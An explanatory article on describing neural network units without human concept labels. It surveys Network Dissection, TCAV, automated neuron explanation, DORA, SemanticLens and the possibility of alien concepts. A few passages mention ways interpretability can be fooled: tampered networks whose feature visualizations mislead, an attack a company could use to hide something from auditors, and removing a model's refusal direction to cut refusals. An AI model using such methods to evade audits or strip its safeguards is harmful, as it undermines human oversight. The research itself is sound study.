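# Describing model units without human concept labels, and the possibility of alien concepts

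## What does it mean to describe a unit without a concept label?

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the numbers in the middle layers come to represent. Interpretability researchers try to find this out, and they usually report what they find as a concept label, a human word or phrase such as "dog", "legal clauses" or "refusal" attached to some part of the network. A label-free description describes the part using only its activity. Such descriptions are of interest partly because networks may use alien concepts, which are distinctions that people have no word or idea for. A method that can only produce human words is poorly suited to finding them.

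### Activations, units and sparse autoencoders

In a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The list is often thousands of numbers long, and a neuron is a single position in it. A neuron's activation pattern is the record of its values across many texts. The texts with the highest values are its top-activating examples.

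Sometimes the pattern has an obvious interpretation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Many other neurons, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions one that responds to a mix of cats and cars.

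A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by spreading each thing over many neurons that it shares with others. Each thing then corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed set of weights across the neurons. A direction's value is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while the direction with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the value 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Neither neuron alone shows that the signal is strong along the first direction and absent along the second. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need.

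If directions matter, someone has to find them, and the most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts out of a large set. An encoder turns the activation list $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. With 4,000 activations and an eightfold expansion, $z$ has 32,000 entries. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the decoder. Training minimises

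$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the latents, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Designers usually also fix the length of each decoder direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all its latents, lengthen the directions to compensate, and lower the loss without switching any latents off.

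Nothing in that formula refers to language. Training produces each latent as a number with a direction attached. Any verbal label is added afterwards, and in practice researchers nearly always add one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers commonly judge even unsupervised methods like this one by whether their results can be given coherent, human-readable labels.

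Neurons, directions and latents all yield one number per input, so "unit" can cover the three of them.

### How labels get attached, and what they miss

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of units in image networks. They assembled a collection of pictures in which most of the concepts come with pixel-by-pixel markings, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For every unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image positions, and counted the unit as "on" wherever it passes that level. The score of a unit for a concept is the overlap of the "on" region with the marked region, summed over the pictures and divided by the area that the two cover together:

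$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{on} \cap \text{marked}|}{|\text{on} \cup \text{marked}|}.$$

Suppose a unit is on at 100 pixels, 150 pixels are marked "dog", and 50 pixels are both. Together the regions cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Suppose also that 400 pixels are marked "grass" and the unit is on at 20 of them. That score is 20/480, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04, so this unit passes for both and gets the higher-scoring label, "dog". It passes for grass even though 80 of the 100 pixels where it is on are not grass. Even for "dog", half of the pixels where it is on are outside the dogs, and the label doesn't describe what the unit responds to there.

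The larger limit is the word list. Bau and colleagues state that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that the collection lacks, and their check with human raters supports this. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91 percent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, raters accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute this shortfall to a lack of suitable low-level concepts in the collection. In a layer between these two, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

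Räz connects this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science. The best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false, because the set may not include the true one. Letting people look at the pictures and choose their own word removes the limit, but it leaves another problem, which Räz traces to W. V. O. Quine: the same region of an image can be described in many ways. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

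Low scores are also poor evidence that a layer holds little information. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, making each new unit a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. But rotation destroys no information, so a network adjusted to read the rotated layer would give exactly the same outputs. A high score does not settle what a unit does either. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that overlap cannot show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept, and adds that only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit.

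Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced the fixed list with user-supplied examples in a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept vector for "striped". TCAV then shifts the activations of each zebra picture slightly along that vector and checks whether the "zebra" output rises. If it rises for 80 pictures out of 100, the score is 0.8.

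Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless vectors, but it can miss cases where people have misunderstood what the examples have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by how close they were to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

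TCAV can test any concept for which a person can gather examples, but it cannot propose concepts itself. Whoever gathers the examples must already be able to sort inputs by the concept. Kim and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they define an interpretation as a map from the space of a network's states to a space of human concepts. An alien concept would lie in the parts of the network's space that, as they concede, the map may fail to explain.

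Automated interpretation doesn't require a list of concepts or a collection of examples of them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 was given text that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on text, and the explanation was scored by how closely the predictions tracked the real values. Of the explanations for all 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

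Those scores are from 2023, and both the describing models and the choice of units have improved since. Two difficulties remain even with a better describing model. The first is that top-activating examples tend to share broad features besides the one that drives the unit. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a paper on labelling image neurons, labels based only on such examples are under-specified. It proposes adding near misses, images that resemble the top examples but barely activate the neuron. The second is that the procedure always produces a phrase. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, ask whether describing models favour simple, atomic answers, such as names of cities, and miss relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement. A bad score shows that a phrase has failed, but not why. OpenAI's researchers listed possible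 reasons, including that the neuron is polysemantic or that it represents a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for".

### A word for every neuron

*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how easily a fixed list yields false labels. Ke and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on about 200 hours of video from one child's point of view, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old, and on transcripts of what adults said to the child. They wanted to know whether the model had learned visual concepts that nobody in the transcripts had named.

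They labelled its neurons with a method called CLIP-Dissect. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match, so each word on a list gets a profile of scores across a set of pictures. Each neuron has a profile of activations across the same pictures, and CLIP-Dissect labels it with the word whose profile is most similar. The list combined the 30,000 most common English words, the vocabulary of the transcripts, and the names of the objects in the test pictures, for a total of 30,427 words after duplicates were removed.

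Labelling each neuron with the most similar word on a list gives every neuron a label, even when the best match is poor. Ke and colleagues show neurons whose labels plainly do not fit the pictures that activate them most, and call these labels spurious. As a control, they replaced the learned weights in the convolution layers of the model's vision network with random ones and labelled the neurons again. The labels still covered about 28 percent of the object names in the test set, compared with slightly under 50 percent for the trained model. Random filters still respond to outline and colour, which may be enough to match a word on such a long list.

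Some of the labels did hold up when tested. Ke and colleagues took the neuron that best matched a name such as "rug", showed the model four pictures, and chose the one that activated the neuron most. For objects that the transcripts never name, this picked the right picture 77 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of the pictures used for labelling came from the same collection as the test, which inflates the result somewhat, but it is still far above chance. The model probably did learn to pick out rugs without hearing the word, which the labelling score alone could not have shown.

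### Three things "label-free" can mean

CLIP-Dissect is label-free in the sense that it needs no annotated data, whereas Network Dissection, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, works only with images whose pixels have been labeled. But CLIP-Dissect still takes its descriptions from a list of 30,427 words, so it has every limit that comes from choosing among given answers.

Automated interpretation is label-free in the sense that it has no fixed vocabulary. Feldhus and Kopf describe the move from predefined concepts to such "open-vocabulary" descriptions as a paradigm shift, and these descriptions can include concepts that nobody listed beforehand. But they are still written in human language, as is the text produced by natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. If a unit has no good description in English, an open vocabulary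 gives the describing model more approximate descriptions to choose from, but none that is both short and exact.

From here on, describing a unit without a concept label means describing it without any words for what it stands for. Such a description might record which inputs activate the unit and how strongly, which other units behave like it, and how the output changes when a researcher removes it. The description still needs words, for example to report that removing the unit made replies longer, but they refer only to inputs, measurements and effects, and none claim to give the unit's meaning.

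### What would count as an alien concept

Pierucci and colleagues call an alien concept a "xeno-representation", meaning a distinction that a model stably represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. If $M$ is the set of all distinctions that the model represents and uses, and $H$ is the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, then the alien concepts are $M \setminus H$. There are endless ways to divide a network's possible internal states into two groups, but nearly all of them are arbitrary, and it is no surprise that arbitrary divisions have no names. A division belongs in $M$ only if some internal structure tracks a regularity across many contexts and takes part in the model's computation in a reproducible way.

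Researchers disagree about whether something without a human description can be a concept. Feldhus and Kopf define concepts as human-understandable descriptions, which makes an alien concept a contradiction in terms. Räz allows that a network may represent something that people cannot grasp, but calls it non-conceptual content. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and explicitly say that it need not have a natural human description. The disagreement is only about how to use the word "concept", and the definition from Barez and colleagues is the useful one here because it lets experiments determine whether alien concepts exist.

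The most common reason a unit wrongly seems alien is that it represents a familiar concept nobody has looked for. The infant model's "rug" neuron, for example, represented an ordinary English word that was missing from the language the model had heard. Similarly, a unit that matches no concept in Network Dissection's collection may only represent a familiar concept that the collection lacks.

New combinations of familiar concepts do not qualify either. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a mermaid, which does not exist but which anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand. Similarly, a unit that responds to sarcastic legal disclaimers in French would surprise its discoverer but could still be described well.

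Some concepts are familiar only to specialists. Chess players speak of forks and pins, but a non-player who looked at a hundred positions containing a fork might see nothing in common. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and used the signs doctors look for as the concepts. A layperson would have had no names for those directions. Whether a unit can be named therefore depends on who tries, and the judges must include the relevant experts before anyone can claim that a concept is alien to people in general.

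The lack of a single word for a concept is even weaker evidence that the concept is alien. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites the Dutch "gezelligheid", a cosy warmth in company, and the Korean "jeong", an affection that grows only with time. English has no single word for either, but a sentence conveys the gist.

The weak point in this definition is the word "adequate". Hewitt and colleagues expect careful study to reveal differences even where a machine concept and a human one seem to match. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single activation that tracked the positive or negative tone of text reasonably well. They suspect that it differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment. If any difference made a concept alien, every unit in every model would qualify and the term would be useless.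 A workable standard is that a label is adequate if someone using it can predict, closely enough for the purpose at hand, when the unit will be active on new inputs and what changing the unit will do. By this standard, adequacy is a matter of degree, and many units will have labels that are only partly adequate.

It is also unclear whether a concept still counts as alien if people could learn it. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes write about concepts that people cannot represent, and sometimes only about concepts that people do not currently have. Hewitt and colleagues clearly use the weaker sense, since they describe certain chess concepts as alien but learnable. The weaker sense is better to work with because researchers can check whether people have a concept now and can try to teach it, but no experiment could show that nobody will ever learn it.

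### Designation and interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a concept without a name can still give us something definite to study. They distinguish two steps that usually occur together: designation, which specifies the internal structure under discussion, and interpretation, which states in human terms what distinction that structure encodes.

Refusal is a good example because it has both a designation and an interpretation. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that is associated with declining a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. The designation is the direction itself, specified by a list of weights, the layer where it applies, and a procedure for finding it again, while the interpretation is the word "refusal".

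Suppose the researchers had never thought of the word "refusal" and had filed the direction as unit 4071. They could still locate it, read its value on any prompt, remove it, and record what the model did next. But they couldn't use the label to form a reasonable expectation about a kind of prompt that nobody had tried. They would have to run the prompt or extrapolate from the pattern of earlier readings.

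A designation can be incomplete even when the name seems right. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which can steer refusal need not be the only place where a model represents refusal, or the whole of that representation. By contrast, researchers can agree on which neuron is the sentiment neuron and measure its activation precisely, but the familiar name doesn't settle what the neuron tracks.

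## What can a unit's activations alone say about it?

Once researchers have specified a unit, they can record how it responds to thousands of inputs and compare that record with those of other units, all without a word for what the unit represents. The comparison can show that two units behave almost identically, or that one behaves unlike any other in its layer. Researchers have also used such comparisons to find units that nobody knew to look for.

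### From activations to distances

Write $f(x)$ for a unit's value on an input $x$. Over a dataset of $N$ inputs, the unit's activation pattern becomes an activation vector,

$$\mathbf{a} = (f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots, f(x_N)).$$

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a concept, like a unit, as a function of the input. The function for "dog", for example, might return 1 for pictures with a dog and 0 for all others. A labelling method searches for the concept whose function is most similar to the unit's function $f$. The same kind of similarity score can compare the unit with a second unit, without any labels.

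Comparing a unit's activations with a second unit's is also much cheaper than comparing them with human labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check one label for one neuron against every picture in their dataset would cost about 600 US dollars. Getting a second unit's activations only requires running the network.

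Some units have values around 0.1 and others around 50, so researchers first standardise each vector: they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. The Pearson correlation $\rho$ is then essentially the average product of the two units' standardised values. It is 1 if the units rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it considers only the order of the values. A common way to turn either of them into a distance is

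$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

which is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1.

The two correlations can give different results. Suppose one unit has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five inputs, and another has 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100. The order is the same, so the Spearman distance is 0. The Pearson correlation is only 0.72, which gives a distance of 0.37. If the 100 is a glitch, Spearman is the better measure. But if the second unit is nearly inactive except on one kind of input, Spearman discards the size of that value, which may be the most informative part of the record.

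A simpler record shows only whether a unit is on or off for each input. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares these records using the Jaccard index, the same overlap score that Network Dissection uses, but with a second unit in place of the human-marked region. The method uses the resulting distances to group similar neurons and match neurons between layers.

### DORA and the Extreme-Activation distance

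A correlation over a whole dataset may combine 50,000 pairs of values, so a researcher who wants to know why two units are close has no obvious place to look. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) instead compares units on small sets of inputs, so a person can inspect everything that went into the comparison.

They divide the dataset into $n$ blocks of $d$ inputs and take from each block the input that activates the unit most. In one demonstration, they used pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and chose 100 pictures for each unit, one from each block of 500. The highest values in the whole dataset are simpler to find but can be unrepresentative. In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, the picture that most activates the output unit for "Siberian husky" belongs to the class "dogsled", because the unit's value is extremely high when a picture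 shows several dogs.

Now take two units, $i$ and $j$, each with its own set of chosen inputs. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average standardised activation of unit $j$ on the inputs chosen for unit $i$. There are four such averages, and they form two vectors:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j).$$

The first vector gives the responses of both units to $i$'s inputs, and the second gives their responses to $j$'s inputs. The Extreme-Activation distance depends on the angle between them:

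$$d_{EA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}.$$

Suppose the vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4), so each unit responds almost as strongly to the other's inputs as to its own. The cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and the distance is √0.04/√2, or about 0.14. If the vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), neither unit responds more than its average to the other's inputs. The cosine is 0 and the distance is about 0.71. When Bykov and colleagues plotted real units, the vectors for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" almost overlapped, while those for "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" were at right angles.

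The relationship can also be lopsided. A unit for huskies and a unit for dogs in general might have the vectors (4, 3) and (0, 4), since pictures of huskies activate both units while pictures of other dogs activate only the dog unit. The distance is then about 0.45, but a researcher has to look at the vectors to see that the husky unit is narrower.

Bykov and colleagues also define a layer-wise version, in which each vector has an entry for every unit in the layer. Two units are then close if their chosen inputs produce similar activity across the whole layer.

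The small sets of inputs help explain surprising distances. The output units for "zebra" and "lionfish" were close, and the pictures that activated both showed black and white stripes. The calculation also found that the units for "broom" and "safe" were close, and a person looking at the pictures that activated both identified the shared feature as a watermark.

### Doing without a dataset

A dataset may not contain what a unit responds to. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a unit in CLIP, which matches pictures with text. The unit appears to respond to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so its top-activating examples there are misleading about what it responds to. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can check the unit against it.

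The second version of the distance therefore uses synthetic inputs, and the name DORA, for "data-agnostic representation analysis", strictly refers to this version. Each input starts as random noise. The procedure works out which small changes would raise the unit's activation, makes them, and repeats this several hundred times. Different starting noise can lead to different images, so Bykov and colleagues make a few for each unit. They then calculate the distance as before, but with raw activations, because standardising would require a dataset.

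### How well the distances work

Bykov and colleagues tested whether the distances between units match human ideas of similarity. They used the output units of image classifiers, because each has a known class, and compared the distances between units with four measures of distance between the class names. Three measures came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific, and one came from Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors based on how people use them.

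In a second test, they trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and the ten handwritten digits. They then gave five standard outlier-detection algorithms only the distances between output units, and checked whether the algorithms picked out the ten digit units. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen digit unit ranks as more anomalous than a randomly chosen photograph unit, so guessing would give 0.5.

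| Distance | Correlation with word distances, 8 ImageNet networks | Correlation with word distances, 8 CIFAR-100 networks | Finding the digit units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Extreme-Activation, real inputs, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Extreme-Activation, real inputs, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Extreme-Activation, synthetic inputs, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
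| Extreme-Activation, synthetic inputs, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The layer-wise distance with real inputs agrees best with the word distances, although plain Pearson correlation agrees almost as well. Bykov and colleagues chose their method's settings by how well it agreed with these same word distances on ResNet18, one of the test networks. That gives the method some advantage, but it also beats Pearson correlation on the seven other ImageNet networks.

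Agreement with WordNet is less clearly desirable. Bykov and colleagues warn against optimising for it, since a network may legitimately solve a task differently from a person. The problem is worse for anyone looking for alien concepts, because if a network groups things in a way that people do not, an accurate distance should disagree with WordNet, and this test would count the disagreement as an error.

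The test with digits avoids this problem because the right answer is known. But it is an easy case, because white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs. The results also depend heavily on the outlier algorithm. With Pearson distances, one algorithm found the digit units perfectly and another scored 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### What the outliers turned out to be

Bykov and colleagues then applied the synthetic version to the inner layers of widely used networks, where nobody had assigned the units a class. They flagged roughly the most anomalous 1 percent of units in a 512-unit layer of ResNet18. The synthetic images for one of these, neuron 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test whether the unit responded to such characters, they added random ones to copies of ordinary pictures and measured how well its activation separated the copies from the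 originals. The score was 0.94, where guessing would again score 0.5, and the unit's nearest neighbours also responded to the characters. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but other researchers had already reported that Chinese watermarks are associated with its "carton" class.

Two other ImageNet networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, also had outliers that responded to Chinese characters. DenseNet121 had another unit that responded to Latin text, which the researchers found only after widening the search from the top 1 percent of outliers to the top 3.5 percent. After they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the unit's score for detecting Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. In CLIP's image network, the strongest of six outliers responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things.

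These discoveries are useful, and a researcher working from a list of expected concepts could easily have missed them. But the units that Bykov and colleagues identified all had ordinary descriptions. An outlier is only a unit that differs from the others in its layer, so a text detector among units for fur, wheels and leaves counts as one. Bykov and colleagues also point out that if many units in a layer share an unwanted behaviour, none of them will be an outlier.

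The follow-up is also biased towards familiar concepts. Someone had to recognise the Chinese characters in the synthetic images before making the pictures with Chinese characters. The same kind of test would not have been possible for a flagged unit whose images looked like meaningless texture.

### Can synthetic inputs be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an image generated to maximise a unit's activation can have nothing to do with what the unit does on real images. They took a feather unit and a donut unit in a trained classifier and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. They then built a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is synthetic. Maximising the new unit's activation produces an image of a donut, although the unit ignores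 donuts in photographs. When they did this to every output unit, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

A second trick needs no added classifier. Synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added components that output zero for every photograph and become active only at those higher levels, where they control how the image is generated. This made all 512 units in one layer yield nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

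Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks, comparing the units activated by real pictures of a class with those activated by the synthetic image of that class. If the synthetic image shows what the network uses to recognize a cat, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They found that the network processes the two along largely different paths. They also proved that synthetic images can guarantee a correct understanding of only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

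This weakens the case for DORA's synthetic version but does not refute it. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic images are far from natural ones, but the angles between vectors for ResNet18's output units were similar with either kind of input. The pairwise distance based on synthetic images also worked about as well for finding the planted digits as the one based on real images. Synthetic inputs therefore seem good enough for choosing which units to examine, provided that real inputs confirm the finding, as the watermarked pictures did.

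*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both the synthetic images and the top-activating real images for a unit. A company that wanted to hide something from an auditor could use it to make both versions of the distance misleading.

### SemanticLens and the second model

DORA measures similarity using the responses of the network under study. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second model instead. They collect the pictures that activate a unit most, crop them to the parts that matter for the unit, and pass the crops through the second model, which turns each one into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the unit. On ImageNet, about 30 pictures were enough for the average to stabilize. Units from different layers or different networks can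 be compared directly because their vectors are in the same space.

Three scores follow from these vectors. Clarity measures how alike a unit's examples are. For $m$ examples with vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_m$, it is the average cosine over all pairs:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j).$$

Three examples with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a clarity of 0.8.

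Dreyer and colleagues measure the redundancy of a set of units by finding each unit's cosine with the most similar other unit in the set, then averaging these values. If units A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and C has 0.2 with A and 0.3 with B, the redundancy is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7.

One way to measure polysemanticity is to split a unit's examples into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. For a unit that responds to both cats and cars, the sums might have a cosine similarity of 0.2, giving a score of 0.8. If the examples were all cats, the sums would be nearly parallel and the score would be close to 0.

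In user studies, the researchers' measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. The scores contain no words, but they depend on what the second model treats as similar. For searching and labelling units, Dreyer and colleagues use versions of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with human captions. CLIP tends to place pictures close together if people would caption them alike, so human categories still influence the results. For the three scores, the default is DINOv2, which works with images alone. This removes the captions, but DINOv2's standard of similarity may not match that of the network under study.

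If a unit responds to a regularity that the second model does not represent, its top examples will be scattered across the second model's space, and its clarity will be low. Clarity will also be low for a unit that responds to nothing in particular, so this measure could fail to distinguish an alien concept from noise. Dreyer and colleagues note that a very abstract concept can also have low clarity, because its examples seem unrelated at first glance.

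High similarity can mislead too. Dreyer and colleagues note that zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them quite differently. DORA has an advantage here because it measures whether the network's own units respond to each other's inputs.

The units that SemanticLens could not match to a concept again responded to familiar things. Dreyer and colleagues examined the units that a network uses to recognise an ox, and labelled them from a list of expected concepts. Some units matched nothing on the list better than they matched empty text. The examples for these units showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen.

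### What top-activating examples leave out

DORA and SemanticLens both describe a unit by the inputs that activate it most. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that these inputs can fail to show when a label is too broad. If a neuron activates for pets, and a dataset has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the top-activating pictures are the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three. "Animal" is ruled out only by the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label and found that only five reliably gave lower scores to labels that were too narrow or too broad. Pearson correlation over all inputs was one of the five, but checking labels against top-activating examples failed.

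The same problem affects comparisons between units. Suppose there are ten pictures: two of pets, four of other animals and four of vehicles. One unit has the value 10 for pets and 0 for everything else. Another has 10 for pets, 9 for other animals and 0 for vehicles. The pet pictures activate both units most, so if all ten pictures form one block, the units' Extreme-Activation distance is 0. But their Pearson correlation over the ten pictures is only 0.48, which gives a distance of 0.51. DORA's smaller blocks help because some will contain no pets, and the inputs chosen for the second unit from those blocks will include other animals. Bykov and colleagues accept that their distance ignores inputs that activate a unit moderately or push its value down, but argue that this matters less for units whose output cannot go below zero.

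An experiment by Dreyer and colleagues suggests that the omission matters in practice. They studied a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and used top-activating examples to find units associated with irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. After they removed 40 of the 512 units in one layer, adding a red tint to pictures of other skin conditions still reduced accuracy on those pictures by more than 20 percent. A plausible explanation is that other units also carried information about redness, but too weakly for it to dominate their top examples.

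Some units may have no clear function to describe. Every unit has 20 inputs that activate it most, even if it responds about equally to everything. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, therefore first check how a unit's activations are distributed. They divide the unit's 99th percentile, the value it exceeds on only 1 percent of inputs, by its median. A unit with a 99th percentile of 8 and a median of 0.5 has a ratio of 16, while one with values of 3 and 2 has a ratio of 1.5. They keep only units whose ratio is above a threshold.

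This filter needs no verbal labels, but it favours units whose activation is usually low. A unit whose activation varies gradually with some property, as the sentiment neuron's does with tone, could fail it. The ratio is undefined for most latents in a sparse autoencoder because their median activation is zero, so the filter would need adjusting to work on them.

The rest of Ji and colleagues' method relies on language. They choose candidate labels from a list, use an image generator to produce images of each one, and check whether the images activate the unit. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" passed with a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" failed with 0.26. This is a better test than relying on the original examples because the images are new. But the image generator needs a phrase, so they cannot use this test on a hypothesis that nobody can put into words.

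### Relations without content

Distances describe only how units relate to one another. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the ten digit units formed a distinct block in the table of distances. Someone who saw only that table would know that the ten units resemble one another and differ from the other 200, but not that they respond to digits.

A researcher can learn more by also looking at which pictures do and don't activate a unit. But any finite list of inputs fits more than one rule. If every dog in a dataset is outdoors, a unit for dogs and a unit for dogs outdoors will have the same activation vector, and only a picture of a dog indoors could distinguish them. The dataset therefore limits which differences between units anyone can see, as ImageNet did for the *Star Wars* unit.

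A unit's activations alone also don't show whether the network uses the unit. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that some neurons contribute nothing to a network's decisions, and such a neuron can still have a consistent activation record. An alien concept, as defined earlier, has to take part in the network's computation, so no activation vector can establish that a unit represents one. Establishing this requires changing the unit and observing the effect on the output.

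Relations between units are most informative when some of the units already have names. Bykov and colleagues mapped the distances between units in CLIP's image network and found the units for India, China and Japan near one another. A researcher who found an unnamed unit among them could reasonably guess that it relates to a place and test the guess on new pictures. The distances offer no such starting point for a group of units that are close to each other but far from any named unit.

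## Can people recognise what a unit responds to without naming it?

People can often recognise something they cannot define. A listener may pick out the one recording by a different composer from a set of five without being able to explain how. Similarly, someone who has seen a few pictures that activate a unit may be able to tell which new pictures will activate it, even with no word for what the pictures share.

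Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a latent interpretable if a person can understand it intuitively and so distinguish inputs that activate it from inputs that don't. They question the common assumption that a latent's meaning must fit into a few words. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, similarly define a feature in image networks by whether people can discern it in experiments. Someone who can recognise what a unit responds to can predict when it will be active, but not necessarily what will happen if a researcher changes it.

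### The two-choice task

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activates a particular unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants could use reference images, some that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it least, and did not have to say what the unit responds to.

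Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82 percent when they were synthetic images made to maximise or minimise the unit's activation. With no reference images, they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even a single strongly activating photograph raised accuracy to 73 percent.

People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it, so the task seems to need only ordinary perception. But these experts knew about neural networks, not about the things in the pictures, so the result doesn't show whether a birdwatcher would do better than others on a unit that responds to one family of birds.

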